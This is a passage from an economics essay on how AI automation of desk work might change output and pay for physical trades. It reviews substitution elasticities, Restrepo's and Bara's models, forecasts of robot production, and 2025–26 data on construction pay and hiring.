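| Elasticity | Output | Pay for physical work | Physical work's share of income | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 times | 4.6 times | 99% | 2.2 times |
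| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 10 times | 73% | 22 times |
| 1 | 12 times | 12 times | 46% | None |
| 2 | 34 times | 5.9 times | 8% | None |

Physical workers do well in every row, but the rows differ in whether these workers get nearly all the income or a small part of a much larger total.

The ceiling of 2.2 may be too low. The weights should be shares of income, and physical work pays less per hour on average. If its share were 35%, the ceiling would be 2.9. AI can also make physical work more productive. If it planned technicians' days so well that they finished 20% more repairs, and raised the output of all other physical workers by as much, the ceiling would rise by 20%.

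Automating some of the physical work helps little at first. With an elasticity of 0.5, making half of it unlimited as well raises the ceiling only to 4.3, while making nine-tenths of it unlimited raises the ceiling to 22. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the scarce tasks weak links and argues more generally that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

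### How large is the elasticity?

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. They take this number from an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below one to above one.

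In an essay on automating remote work, Epoch AI estimates that people could do 34% of job tasks remotely. Its pessimistic lower bound for the elasticity of substitution between remote and other tasks is 0.5, a figure borrowed from studies of how people divide spending between food and everything else. At that elasticity, automating all the remote tasks would roughly double US output. At an elasticity of 10, it would raise output more than tenfold. The doubling assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into other work. If none did, the same formula would cap output at about 1.5 times its current level.

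Epoch AI prefers a high elasticity partly because of the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the formula to these figures gives an elasticity of 12.9, which the essay itself advises treating with great caution. But most of those workers went on doing the same tasks at home. This shows that many tasks didn't need an office, but it doesn't show that more desk work can replace physical work such as plumbing. Farms, hospitals and warehouses also stayed open, so much physical work continued.

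The essay's other evidence is on skilled and unskilled workers. Most of 682 published estimates put the elasticity of substitution between them at 1 to 3, and correcting for publication bias might raise it to about 4. However, a graduate can stack shelves if necessary, so workers can be easy to swap even when the tasks they usually do are not. All these estimates also come from fairly small changes. A household might accept an older kitchen in return for ten times as much legal advice, but a further hundredfold increase in advice would be worth very little to it. For increases as large as AI could bring, an elasticity below one seems more plausible.

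History suggests that the limits are real but not fixed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so moving a task from people to machines keeps raising productivity for years. They attribute around half of past growth to automation, according to a summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026). Their model nevertheless implies slow gains from AI. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that it puts output only 4% higher by 2040. Coey thinks weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do.

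### Restrepo's model

All these ceilings depend on people continuing to do the physical work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, asks what happens if people eventually don't have to. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use along with the computing. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit.

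Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing, or its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, can stay at its present level without holding back the rest of the economy.

He proves that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. Suppose people did all the boiler repairs and machines did everything else. As the rest of the economy grew, each repair would become more and more valuable, while the computing needed to do one would stay finite. Eventually a repair would be worth more than anything else that computing could produce, so someone would use the computing for repairs.

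After that, the cost of computing limits what people can earn. If replacing an hour of a technician's work uses up computing and energy that could otherwise have produced $60 worth of goods, then the technician's hour is worth $60. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the supply of computing, *H* is the amount of computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is what a unit of computing produces. Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). As *Q* grows and *H* doesn't, that share falls towards zero. People still doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise machines would do that work too.

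Pay does not have to fall even if labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo argues that average pay can't end up below its old level, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they did before. The argument weakens if the group also needs land or minerals that automated producers are bidding for. In *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian make this objection and add that Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, so workers in a partly automated economy could still lose from further automation.

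Thompson and colleagues also think the transition could be very slow, because some abilities might need enormous amounts of computing. As an example, in October 2025 they cited a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. But by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test physical work, so this improvement is only weak evidence about tasks such as boiler repair.

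For someone choosing a trade, how pay changes during automation matters more than where it ends up. Restrepo finds that pay adjusts gradually if a shortage of computing power delays automation, but not if the delay comes from not knowing how to automate a task. In that case, workers who can still do the task earn a scarcity premium, and their pay drops suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks. Physical work in 2026 looks more like the second case, since robots still fail at many tasks whatever the budget. Todd describes a model from Epoch AI in which pay also rises and then falls sharply. Under its default assumptions, average pay rises about tenfold and then collapses in the late 2030s, but if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, it keeps rising indefinitely.

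### Bara's extension

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Marc Bara argues that physical work could preserve workers' share of income. He says he relaxes Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take the same computing power to automate, but Restrepo's model already lets that requirement differ by task. If physical tasks require a million times as much computing power as desk work, they are automated later, but workers' share still falls to zero as long as the requirement is finite and computing power keeps growing.

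To avoid that result, Bara assumes that some essential physical tasks are impossible to automate, however much computing is available. Human work then keeps its value forever, but only because of that assumption. Alternatively, he assumes that computing stops growing. Workers would then keep some share of income in Restrepo's model too, whether or not physical work is especially hard to automate.

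The size of the share also comes from Bara's assumption that the elasticity is exactly one, which fixes the share of income that goes to each kind of work. If people did all the physical work, their share would rise towards 100% with an elasticity of 0.5 and fall towards zero with an elasticity of 2. If only one physical task were impossible to automate, people would do only that task, so there would be no reason to expect them to keep the whole share that goes to physical work.

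In Bara's numerical example, automating either desk work or physical work takes a finite amount of computing, and workers eventually earn nothing. He assumes that replacing an hour of desk work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, and computing grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over desk work after 11.5 years, which cuts workers' share of income from 100% to 50%. They take over physical work after 92 years, and the share falls to zero.

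Even the 92-year figure seems to depend on a mistake in the units. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI computers had a capacity of about 10²² operations a second in 2025, but his example starts with 10²² a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the starting figure should be about 3 × 10²⁹ a year. With that correction, machines take over physical work after six years. But the example has only half a million workers, and with the 160 million in the US, the takeover would take about 35 years. None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody knows how much computing a job like repairing a boiler needs, and physical work requires robot bodies as well as computing.

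### Robots that build robots

The strongest case against a lasting ceiling is that cheap intelligence could produce more physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which by the essay's estimate could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year. Finally, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. The last stage relies on technology that doesn't exist, and the tenfold estimate for the first seems optimistic, since better instructions don't make mortar set faster.

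The yearly doubling has better support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast US industries could grow if robots did all the work and the industries reinvested everything they made. The calculation uses government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year, or in somewhat under two years counting construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

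Today's economy grows much more slowly because there is little point in building a second factory without workers to staff it. The feedback argument also mostly doesn't apply to the calculation, because copying a machine that already works doesn't require new experiments. Slow tests would delay the development of better robots much more than the production of additional ones.

Binder mainly assumes that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot well enough to do physical work. He points out that remotely controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s. But in 2026 the best general-purpose models were much better at deciding what to do than at precise movement. His cost estimate is also optimistic. He supposes that a $30,000 robot does $30-an-hour work around the clock and so pays for itself in six weeks, while Agility expects its next robot to cost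 $400,000 over five years.

Some tasks might also stay with people. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone else could move into that task. Anthropic estimates that about 12% of US working time goes on physical work that today's robots can't do in any setting. By the same reasoning, if machines did everything else, output could grow only about eightfold, and only if office workers could learn to do the work of nurses and repair technicians.

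Thompson and colleagues object that growth needs scarce materials as well as labour. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth more, pushing the doubling time closer to two years.

The start would be slower in any case, because few robots exist to build the next ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The world's supply of precision gears, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million a year would clearly be achievable by the end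 of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These estimates leave out any help from robots in building robots.

Those limits would cause only a short delay if production doubled every year. If factories made 10 million humanoids in 2031 and doubled production annually, they would have made a billion in total by the end of 2037. Starting with 2 million would delay that to 2039. It is harder to know whether factories could keep doubling production. American fighter-plane production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year during the Second World War, but that growth drew workers and materials from the rest of the economy. No country has doubled its entire industrial output every year.

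### Who gains from scarcity

Korinek and colleagues estimate how AI might affect pay, leaving out advances in robotics. They divide American workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62%, and everyone else. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in the other jobs is then 33.6% higher than it would have been without AI, and pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower. In the middle scenario, pay in the other jobs is 5.9% higher and cognitive pay hardly changes. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios.

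Office workers who change jobs would reduce the pay gain for people already doing physical work. In the extreme scenario, if office pay could fall immediately, nearly all office workers would keep their jobs at much lower pay, and pay in other jobs would be 70% higher than without AI. If office pay adjusted very slowly, employers would lay off many more office workers, and pay in other jobs would be only 21% higher, mostly because more office workers would move into those jobs.

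The simple formula suggests that new physical workers hold down pay most early on. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling cognitive work raises physical workers' pay by 88%, but only by 34% if the physical workforce also grows by half. Once cognitive work has grown tenfold, the same influx makes much less difference, with pay rising to 3.4 times its original level instead of 3.8 times.

More newcomers would enter the jobs that are quicker to learn. Someone who loses an office job can learn to pack boxes in days, while an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. Hand packers would therefore face more competition from former office workers than electricians would, in addition to facing more from robots. Korinek and colleagues don't capture this, because in their model anyone who changes jobs immediately earns the new occupation's full wage.

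AI guidance could shorten the training, as it might in laboratories. Autor and Thompson found that automation tends to raise pay when it removes a job's less expert tasks and to lower it when it removes the most expert ones. A boiler technician's most expert task may well be finding the fault. If an AI model took that over, technicians' pay could fall, although cheaper repairs might bring in more work.

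The model may exaggerate how well builders and cooks would do, because it leaves out a possible fall in demand for their work. In the extreme scenario, the total paid to cognitive workers is 31% lower than it would have been, while income from capital is 81% higher. Owners of AI companies might spend less of that money on loft conversions and restaurant meals than accountants and programmers would have.

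### Pay and hiring in the trades, 2025 and 2026

AI has raised demand for manual work most visibly in data-centre construction. In the US, spending on building data centres was running at about $40 billion a year in mid-2025, nearly 30% more than a year earlier, according to the Census Bureau. Late that year the hiring platform Skillit reported that workers on data-centre projects earned about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects. Part of the difference probably comes from overtime and a greater share of electricians, who earn more than labourers on any site.

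The wider construction industry was much weaker, and total US construction employment hardly grew in 2025. Associated Builders and Contractors, an employers' group, estimated that the industry needed to attract 439,000 extra workers in 2025 but only 349,000 in 2026. Although these figures are estimates of need and not counts of vacancies, a general shortage of workers caused by AI should have raised them.

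More young people seem to be training for trades. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, enrolment at American community colleges that focus on vocational courses was nearly 20% higher in spring 2025 than in spring 2020. Much of that rise came before AI could do much office work, and tuition costs are an obvious alternative explanation. The extra trainees will eventually hold down the pay that attracted them.

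None of this is good evidence that cheap desk work is already raising pay for physical work. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI's share of the economy's tasks in mid-2026 was only about 1.4% (they assume that AI can affect 14% of tasks and that people use it for a tenth of the work in those tasks), and they call its effects on the labour market so far relatively muted. An effect that small can't explain a 32% difference in pay. Electricians on these sites are earning more because technology companies are rushing to build data centres, and that demand will fall when the building slows, even if AI keeps taking over office work.

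Pay in other physical jobs would help distinguish the two explanations. A construction boom raises pay mainly for electricians, pipefitters and others who can work on the sites. If cheap desk work were making all physical work scarce, cooks, cleaners and care workers in towns where nobody is building a data centre should also see their pay rise faster than office pay.
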